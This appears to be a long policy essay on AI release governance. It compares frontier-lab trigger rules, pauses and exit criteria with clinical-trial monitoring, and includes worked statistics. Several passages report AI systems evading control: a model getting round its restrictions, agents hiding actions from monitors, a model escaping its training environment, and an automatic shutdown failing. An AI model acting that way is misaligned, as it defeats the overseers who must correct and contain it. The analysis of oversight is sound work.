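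The board gives the sponsor only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide on the recommendation. The sponsor is free to reject the advice, but it would find it hard to hide a rejection from the FDA, which must approve a drug before the company can sell it. The FDA recommends that sponsors tell it about every board recommendation that concerns safety, and it can ask for the board's records once the trial is over.

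The FDA's 2006 guidance still applies. The 2024 draft will replace it once final, but the draft is neither final nor in effect, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* by Advarra, a company that reviews clinical trials. Both documents are recommendations, except where they describe legal requirements.

An AI developer can't be kept ignorant of its own model in this way. Its staff use the model every day, and its safety engineers need to study the failures to fix them. But it can hide some results from the people who decide on the release. An outside organisation could write a set of tasks, keep them secret, score the model and tell the decision-makers only whether it had crossed the boundary. Hiding the score matters most while anyone can still change the test. Executives who have seen a score of 47%, for example, shouldn't decide whether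 a cutoff of 45% was too low.

Speed is a bigger obstacle, because tests of a new model may last only two weeks. The FDA warns that a board may be of little use if it can't meet before a trial finishes, and suggests planning pauses so that the board can review the results before more patients enrol. A developer would therefore need a planned pause before each release and a standing board that already knew its previous models, much as some boards now oversee all the trials of one drug.

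### Guidelines or binding rules

Trial boards treat their stopping boundaries as guidelines, because a boundary covers one outcome, using the data received so far, and the board also has to consider everything else. In CAST, late reports of deaths would have brought an early result back below the boundary.

Anthropic found its first policy too rigid. The policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic said it had finished one round three days late because its testers were improving their methods, and that the delay had produced better evidence. It also found that the schedule pushed teams to test often rather than well, so it extended the interval to six months.

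The argument for binding rules is that a plan's error rates hold only if people follow the plan. The earlier rule-out trigger with 100 tasks, for example, wrongly clears 3.7% of dangerous models and escalates 14% of tolerable ones. If a committee overruled one alarm in five at random, it would clear 23% of dangerous models and still escalate 11% of tolerable ones.

A good committee would do better than that. Suppose it overruled half of the false alarms but only one in 20 of the true alarms. False alarms would fall to 7%, but misses would more than double, to 8.5%. If the prior probability of danger was 20%, the committee would be worth using only if a miss was less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

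Specific rules also make failures visible. The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety buffer Anthropic's policy required. Anthropic could identify the missing buffer because the policy gave a figure for it. If the policy had required only "adequate" testing, the company could have argued that it had complied.

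A rule can bind the committee in one direction only. The committee could escalate whenever it saw good reason, even if the results had not crossed the boundary. To overrule an alarm, it would need a reason from a list agreed beforehand, such as a grading error, and the consent of someone with no stake in the release. Extra escalations can't increase the number of missed dangers, so the planned limit on misses would still hold if the committee stuck to the list and corrected only real errors.

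### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

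The board and the trust must approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. It deserves extra scrutiny because every developer can say the same about the others, and all of them can then release dangerous models. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise make the decision, also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and so may determine whether the board's approval is needed.

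Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have them finish their review before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, the review can come after the decision, whereas a trial board advises the sponsor before the sponsor decides.

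The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic changed its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, models don't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that steady progress could simply continue.

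That definition may be sensible, but it took effect a week before the 15 July cutoff for models in Anthropic's next risk report. In a trial, people who had seen the interim results could not normally redefine the outcome. Anthropic could avoid suspicion by applying both the old and new wording to any model already in testing.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company insiders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and top leadership decides. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company has to approve a release.

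### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have recently given outsiders a closer view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could require redactions but not veto their conclusions. Anthropic said that publishing some information relevant to its safety work would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoning. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture.

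In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions.

| | A trial's monitoring board | METR's team at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The sponsor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they see | Comparisons that the sponsor does not see | Roughly what an employee sees | What they need for the agreed questions |
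| What they publish | Usually nothing during the trial | Their findings, after any redactions | Their findings, after any redactions or delays that OpenAI requests |
| Whether they can block a decision | No | No | No |

In a trial, the board knows more about the results than the sponsor does. Embedded evaluators know at most what the company knows, and the public knows less than either. For example, in METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on the missing material.

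In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report that METR reviewed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

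The difference in wording would have mattered under a rule-out trigger set at two. According to the private version, Anthropic could not rule out having crossed that line, so the trigger would have fired, but someone who read only the public version would have thought it had not. Evaluators who see both versions can correct that impression, but METR did not publish its review until November, about three months after the report.

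Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

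Some of these objections would also disqualify trial boards. Sponsors choose their members, boards can only advise, and experts in a small field tend to know one another. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. But Gyges is right about authority that a developer can revoke. If a drug company dismissed its board for unwelcome advice, the FDA could still ask for the board's records and refuse to approve the drug. A developer that ended its agreement with an evaluator would risk mainly its reputation.

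Rules about personal ties could also be stricter. Anthropic's policy bars people from its outside reviews if they have a financial interest in the company, or are related to, dating or living with anyone who works there, but it allows close friendships and shared offices. An evaluator could reduce the remaining risk by having someone without those ties write the final judgement.

### Pressure to find no danger

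Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The pressure came from the consequences of finding otherwise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

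Such pressure can make a clearance much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose assessors normally clear 90% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. If the prior probability of danger is 20%, a clearance lowers it to 1.4%. If pressure leads them to clear 30% of dangerous models, a clearance lowers it only to 7.7%. A developer with a break-even probability of 2% could rely on the first clearance but not the second, and nobody outside the company could tell which kind it was.

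A company can relieve the pressure by giving the judgement to people who don't bear the consequences of a finding, as clinical trials do. It can also make those consequences less severe, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its commitment to pause with goals that it can change.

Karnofsky prefers flexible goals to hard commitments partly because assessors can then describe a danger without automatically stopping the company's work. Anthropic adds in its policy that a fixed list of protections for future models proved too rigid, and that it can't promise to meet its strictest standards if its competitors don't. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress in public. Public goals are meant to get different parts of a company to work together on something that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

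There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It compared the system's results with those of reward programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A hard commitment would have suited this project poorly because nobody knew whether the research would succeed, and a company facing a penalty for failure would probably have promised something easier.

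Critics of the change argue that it removes the discipline that made the policy valuable. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company will most want to treat the commitment as a goal. Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges whether it has met them and can revise them. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't meet it, but this is a weak promise. A goal to build a better jailbreak-finder also doesn't specify when a release has to wait.

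Anthropic still has some firmer commitments, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match those protections or delay. Both commitments are rule-in triggers, so neither applies when the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, and Anthropic can continue.

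Both sides can find support in what Anthropic did in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The announcement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, a document in which US law penalises misleading statements. If Karnofsky is right, a company should find this easier to admit when it doesn't have to pause as a result.

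But the finding left it unclear which duties applied. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy requires outside review for reports on *models* that cross the threshold, so a company that has crossed it because of a forecast about models it hasn't built could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. A better rule would specify which duties apply in that case.

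Anthropic has also slowed down without a rule requiring it to. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. On the same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. This is good evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would do so if a competitor were about to overtake it. Outsiders also can't hold the company to a delay it chose itself.

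Critics are right that some promises should be binding, but the old pause commitment was a poor candidate because Anthropic could rewrite it when it became inconvenient, and did. A developer is more likely to keep a commitment to turn on an easy-to-run filter whenever an outside scorer reports that a model has crossed a boundary. Such a commitment also puts little pressure on the assessors. Decisions about halting development need more judgement, and the people who make them should not be the ones who judge the test results.

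### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York also requires a published framework and reports on the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

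SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and decide how much evidence it needs, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to escalate at four successes in 100 tasks breaks the law if it ignores a fourth success, while one that promises to "consider all relevant evidence" probably complies whatever it does. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every framework to include a boundary, a burden of proof and the name of the person who decides, even if companies still chose the details.

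The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin. The company still makes the first judgment, but it must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It also sends a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding and carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

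Anthropic has proposed a stronger law for the United States. The Decoder reports that the plan would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. On this point, the plan would be stricter than the rules for trials, which let sponsors choose their own boards. It would also penalize false statements and let the government block risky models.

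In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that developers have to slow down enough to build AI safely. Amodei set out five principles for legislation in November 2026. As Stanton reports, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles would limit the use of AI to improve itself and the speed of progress across the industry.

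One way to limit self-improvement would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for this work, long enough for some automated tests but not for a laboratory study.

The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Such a process would have helped in June 2026, when the government restricted Fable 5 without an agreed standard for judging the evidence.

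The process would still need to assign the burden of proof. Read literally, Amodei's wording is a rule-in trigger, since the government would have to show that the risk was unacceptable before it could act. US drug law puts the burden on the company, which has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. If neither side could prove its case, a model could be released under the first approach but not under the second. A law could combine the two by requiring the developer to rule out danger before a wide release and the government to show danger before halting training.

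Congress may take up some of these ideas after Democrats gain control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

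## Act on the trigger, and know when to stand down

When a result crosses a boundary, the developer usually has to respond before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. In a graded response, the developer reacts to the first credible signal by applying holding measures, such as a stricter filter or a limit on who can use the model, and setting a deadline for confirming evidence. By the deadline, it either escalates fully or stands down. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the default is to escalate under a rule-out trigger and to stand down under a rule-in trigger.

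### Why holding measures can have a lower trigger

Suppose a filter would prevent 50 units of harm a year if a model is dangerous, but would block legitimate work worth 1 unit a year either way. Making the filter permanent takes another 3 units in engineering and lost contracts, which the developer can't recover if the alarm proves false. The permanent filter therefore costs 4 units in its first year, and by the break-even formula it is worth having only if the probability of danger is above 8% (4/50). A two-week version built from existing tools avoids the extra 3 units, so it is worth having above 2% (1/50). At a probability of 5%, the developer should switch on the temporary filter and keep testing.

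The trigger is lower because the developer puts off a commitment that it might regret. The short duration itself does not lower the trigger, since two weeks of filtering impose a twenty-sixth of the burden of a full year but also prevent only a twenty-sixth as much harm.

Some temporary measures are hard to undo. A developer can switch off a filter in minutes, but it can't recover the weeks lost to a paused training run. The deadline matters because a developer that keeps renewing a temporary measure can end up with a permanent one without ever deciding that it was worthwhile. The deadline should leave enough time for the test that could settle the question. If experts need three weeks for that test and the deadline is one week, the developer will fall back on the default in almost every case.

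### Astra, from suspicion to finding

OpenAI went through these stages with Astra in the summer of 2026. In early August, internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It began moving work on its more capable models into isolated environments with restricted network access and tightened the protection of their weights. Monitors now covered every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

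On 18 August, OpenAI described wider changes to its research. Any work that ran model-written code now needed stronger isolation. The company had also designed its network controls so that one compromised component could not open a route to the internet alone. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

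On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

Automated tests had raised the suspicion, but expert-led testing did the most to resolve it. The experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it escaped the barrier that confines web pages and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI did not say how many hardened systems were needed to meet the threshold's requirement of "many", so the finding still depended on judgement.

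The finding took 25 days to reach. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

### What the framework required

The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the large run but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run before announcing the finding.

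The framework, read literally, allowed this. It requires additional safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only expects to reach the Critical level, but it doesn't require a halt. By the time OpenAI announced its finding, it believed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, so by its own account it had no reason to keep waiting. A full halt in August would also have stopped the small training runs that OpenAI was using to test its safeguards. A partial pause is a reasonable temporary measure if someone can check that the remaining work meets the controls.

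The standard for resuming is the weak point. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Two weeks before the Astra finding, Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard for judging the restart.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls the framework's exit condition circular. "Unfinished" would be more accurate, because OpenAI's staff must set a measure of effectiveness and a target for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figures for the Critical level. The post also argues that developers across the industry have published many conditions for triggering a response but almost none for ending one. The main exception is security for model weights, for which RAND has defined a series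 of levels. The post also mentions Alaga and Schuett's proposal to set a higher bar for resuming work than for stopping it, but that proposal does not define adequate safeguards for each capability.

OpenAI still went further that month than Anthropic, its main competitor, though neither company stopped work altogether. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company argues its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

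### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI imposed the restrictions of 7 August because of what Astra might be able to do. The two-week training pause it also announced in August was a response to its agents' actions in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training.

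OpenAI paused again after a research model reached an outside service from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The table also includes an earlier pause, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July.

| Reason for the pause | What OpenAI paused | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| A model built for long tasks got round its restrictions | Internal use of that model | New monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour when staff replayed earlier cases |
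| The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and some larger runs for longer | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Astra might have reached the Critical level | Astra activities that fell short of the new controls | Each activity had to meet the controls |
| The September incident | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI had fixed the flaws and tested its defences again |

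In September, before resuming training, OpenAI stated its conditions for doing so. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a fresh run with further work on alignment. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, and announced the restart on 23 October.

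OpenAI made the decision itself, but BNN Bloomberg does not identify who approved it. Three days before the restart, OpenAI had said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

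*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the approval process in those guidelines. A second member of staff looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This rightly makes it harder to restart a run than to stop one, although everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice, so the October restart may not have followed them in full.

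Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should be the only judge of when to try again. There is good reason to involve someone else. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its large run under new requirements. The incident may not have involved that run, but the summer's security work had still left a weakness. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that they had not verified the fixes. A restart rule could require outside testers to repeat the original attack on the repaired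 system before training resumes.

The incident also exposed a fault in OpenAI's fastest response. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off an alert, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible rule-out trigger. In September the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

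Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because someone had acknowledged the alert. Only a finding that the alert is false should cancel the shutdown. The developer should also rehearse the shutdown regularly.

### How medicine lifts a suspension

A drug company often can't restart a suspended trial on its own. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as giving a higher dose. The FDA can impose a hold because participants face an unreasonable risk, or because the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. In the second case the hold works like a rule-out trigger, since the trial stops even though nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous.

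The FDA has to explain the hold in writing within 30 days, so the company gets a list of what it must fix, even if nobody could have written that list before the problem appeared. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to respond, and the trial can't resume until the agency gives permission. An AI developer could likewise publish its conditions for resuming soon after each pause begins, and let an outside body decide whether it has met them.

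Regulators can still disagree about when to resume. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine worldwide after a British participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA did not let the American trial resume until 23 October.

The American pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine shows how much a short holding period can accomplish. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving it. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the known cases amounted to less than one per million. But the combination was very unusual, and the standard drug for clots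 could make it worse, so doctors needed a warning. Two other vaccines were available, so the pause did much less harm than it otherwise would have.

The CDC's advisory committee met the next day but put off a decision because it had too little data. By its second meeting, on 23 April, investigators had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. The known rate had roughly doubled, yet the committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to again recommend the vaccine for all adults. The agencies lifted the ten-day pause that day and added a warning about the clots.

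They resumed because they could now compare the danger with the benefit. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases of the clotting condition but prevent 297 hospital admissions for COVID-19. The balance was far more favourable for older women. Doctors also knew how to recognise and treat the condition. An AI developer can likewise end a pause by showing that it can manage a real danger, without having to show that the alarm was false.

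Critics feared that the pause would put people off vaccination. In a survey that the health research organisation KFF ran in the second half of April, 46% of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, against 69% for each of the other two. But there was no sign of a general turn against vaccination, as 64% had already had a COVID-19 vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, up from 61% in March. The survey can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the clots, which people would probably have heard about anyway. Vaccination did slow after mid-April, but by then many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had a vaccine.

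The agencies kept monitoring the vaccine after they allowed its use again. By the spring of 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

### Why safeguards tend to stay

Anthropic left open the possibility of removing or adjusting the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, but it does not appear to have announced a return to ASL-2. The condition for removing them was harder to meet once its models had entered the grey zone. Anthropic has instead adjusted its safeguards by making its classifiers cheaper to run and narrowing the biology filter on Fable 5.

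Safeguards stay in place partly because each new model is usually more capable than the last. By the time a developer has enough evidence to clear the old model, the new one needs the same protection. Safeguards also stay because whoever removes one will be blamed for any attack that follows, while the people whose legitimate work it blocks may never know who decided to keep it.

Safeguards also make it harder to gather the evidence that would justify removing them. In the earlier example of Wald's test, where the tolerable rate was 1 incident in 1,000 runs and the dangerous rate was 5, a thousand runs without an incident cut the odds that the model was dangerous to about a fiftieth. Suppose a filter prevents 95% of incidents. The expected rates fall to 0.05 and 0.25 in 1,000, and the same thousand runs without an incident now cut the odds by only 18%. A year without incidents while the filter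 is on is therefore little reason to turn it off. The developer has to test the model without the filter in a secure setting.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. The rule doesn't provide a way to lower safeguards when a model turns out to be harmless, and it could let OpenAI lower them while a model is still dangerous.

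Leaving a filter on for good does little harm if the filter imposes little burden. Keeping a burdensome safeguard does more harm, and it also affects later decisions. A developer that expects every emergency restriction to become permanent has to count years of needless restriction as part of the harm of a false alarm, so it will wait for stronger evidence before imposing one. The case for a low trigger therefore depends on having a realistic way to lift the restriction later.

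### Workable exit criteria

The developer needs evidence that its safeguards now work before it ends a halt, and evidence that the model is safe without those safeguards before it removes them.

Before restarting a halted run, the developer should reproduce the original failure on the old system and show that it no longer happens on the new one. People who did not build the fix should then attack it. If they fail in 60 independent attempts, the rule of three puts the success rate of such attacks below about 5%. Replaying a handful of past cases provides much weaker evidence. OpenAI tested the monitoring behind its July decision on what it called a small set of past cases. Even if that set had 20 independent cases and the monitor caught every serious one, the true rate of serious misses could be as high as 14%. The developer should also show that its automatic shutdown works, and an outside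 tester should confirm the main results before training resumes.

Removing safeguards needs stronger evidence than keeping them on.

| | Enough to keep holding measures on | Needed to stand down |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | One credible sign that the model may have crossed the threshold | Results on new tasks that rule out the threshold, with safeguards off and strong elicitation |
| The original signal | Nobody has explained it | The developer has traced it to an error, such as leaked answers, or much stronger evidence outweighs it |
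| Approval | Any one of the people named in the rule | All of them, and an outsider with no stake in the release |
| Public use | No evidence needed | A trial with a small group of customers, lasting as long as monitors usually need to discover an incident |

The break-even formula gives a single probability, but a developer should remove a safeguard only when the probability of danger is well below it. Switching is disruptive, and developers have a motive to keep testing until a result looks reassuring. With a single cutoff, random variation in test scores can also turn safeguards on and off repeatedly. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the cutoff, its safeguards are on, and the developer tests it every month on new tasks. On average, half the results will fall on each side, so the safeguards will change about six times in a year. If the developer removes them only when the score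 is at least 1.64 standard errors below the cutoff, they will change about once.

Under the stricter rule, this model still has a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared at each test. Over 12 tests, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 46%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts or use a clearing boundary designed for repeated tests.

A strict standard doesn't have to keep harmless models under stronger safeguards. In the earlier rule-out example with 100 tasks, 86% of tolerable models passed. If a harmless model fails because the test was too small, the remedy is a larger test.

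The developer can also stand down in steps. It should first relax the safeguard that does the most harm to legitimate users relative to the protection it gives, and relax monitoring last. If a new signal appears, the developer should restore the holding measures without another debate about whether the old alarm was justified.

Every restriction should also have a review date, and what happens by default on that date should depend on how disruptive the restriction is. A filter that causes little disruption can stay on unless the developer has met the exit criteria. A halt to development should be reviewed early, and the people responsible must then publish what evidence is still missing and when they expect to have it. The halt should not expire automatically, because a developer could then end it by waiting.

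## A complete trigger rule with numbers

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The developer has 200 independent tasks that resemble steps in an attack. As in the earlier examples, it can tolerate a model that succeeds on 2% of such tasks and considers one that succeeds on 8% dangerous. The numbers here illustrate a method and are not recommended thresholds.

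Cancer researchers write similar rules for stopping trials over side effects. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* advises statisticians to ask the doctors planning a trial for the highest side-effect rate they would accept and a higher rate they would not. The statisticians then simulate the trial and adjust the cutoff until the rule seldom stops a treatment with the acceptable rate and usually stops one with the unacceptable rate. If a trigger rule checks a simple count twice, the developer can calculate the error rates exactly, without simulation.

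### Two looks, 100 tasks apart

The developer escalates fully if the model succeeds on 6 or more of the first 100 tasks. Otherwise, it runs the other 100 and escalates fully if the model succeeds on 8 or more of the 200. If the model succeeds on 7 or fewer of the 200, it keeps its existing safeguards.

A model with success rate p has this chance of succeeding on exactly k of 100 tasks:

C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

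Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 100. To find the false-alarm rate, the developer adds up the probabilities of all the ways a tolerable model could reach a boundary.

| Successes at the first look | Chance for a tolerable model | Further successes needed | Chance of getting them | Chance of a false alarm by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.26% | 8 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
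| 1 | 27.07% | 7 | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 27.34% | 6 | 1.55% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 18.23% | 5 | 5.08% | 0.93% |
| 4 | 9.02% | 4 | 14.10% | 1.27% |
| 5 | 3.53% | 3 | 32.33% | 1.14% |
| 6 or more | 1.55% | 0 | 100% | 1.55% |

The total is about 5.4%. The same calculation for a dangerous model gives an 82% chance of escalation at the first look and 17% at the second, so the rule misses about 0.8% of dangerous models.

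A single test on all 200 tasks, with a cutoff of 8, would have a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. Adding the halfway look raises that rate by half a percentage point, leaves the miss rate unchanged, and catches most of the dangerous models after half the testing.

A developer might instead set the cutoffs at 5 in 100 and 8 in 200, because each on its own keeps false alarms to about 5% (5.1% and 4.9%). Used together, they give a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. The cutoff of 5 catches 91% of dangerous models at the first look, so a developer could reasonably choose it, but reporting the false-alarm rate as 5% would be a mistake.

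A real model's success rate can also be between the two rates. A model that succeeds on 5% of tasks would trigger full escalation 79% of the time.

### When to apply holding measures

The developer also needs to know what to do while the second 100 tasks are running. Suppose it puts the prior probability of danger at 10% and considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability of danger is then 1/21, or about 4.8%.

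| Successes in the first 100 tasks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.5% | Keep the existing safeguards and continue testing |
| 4 | 0.59 | 6% | Apply holding measures and continue testing |
| 5 | 2.5 | 22% | Apply holding measures and continue testing |
| 6 | 10.8 | 55% | Escalate fully |

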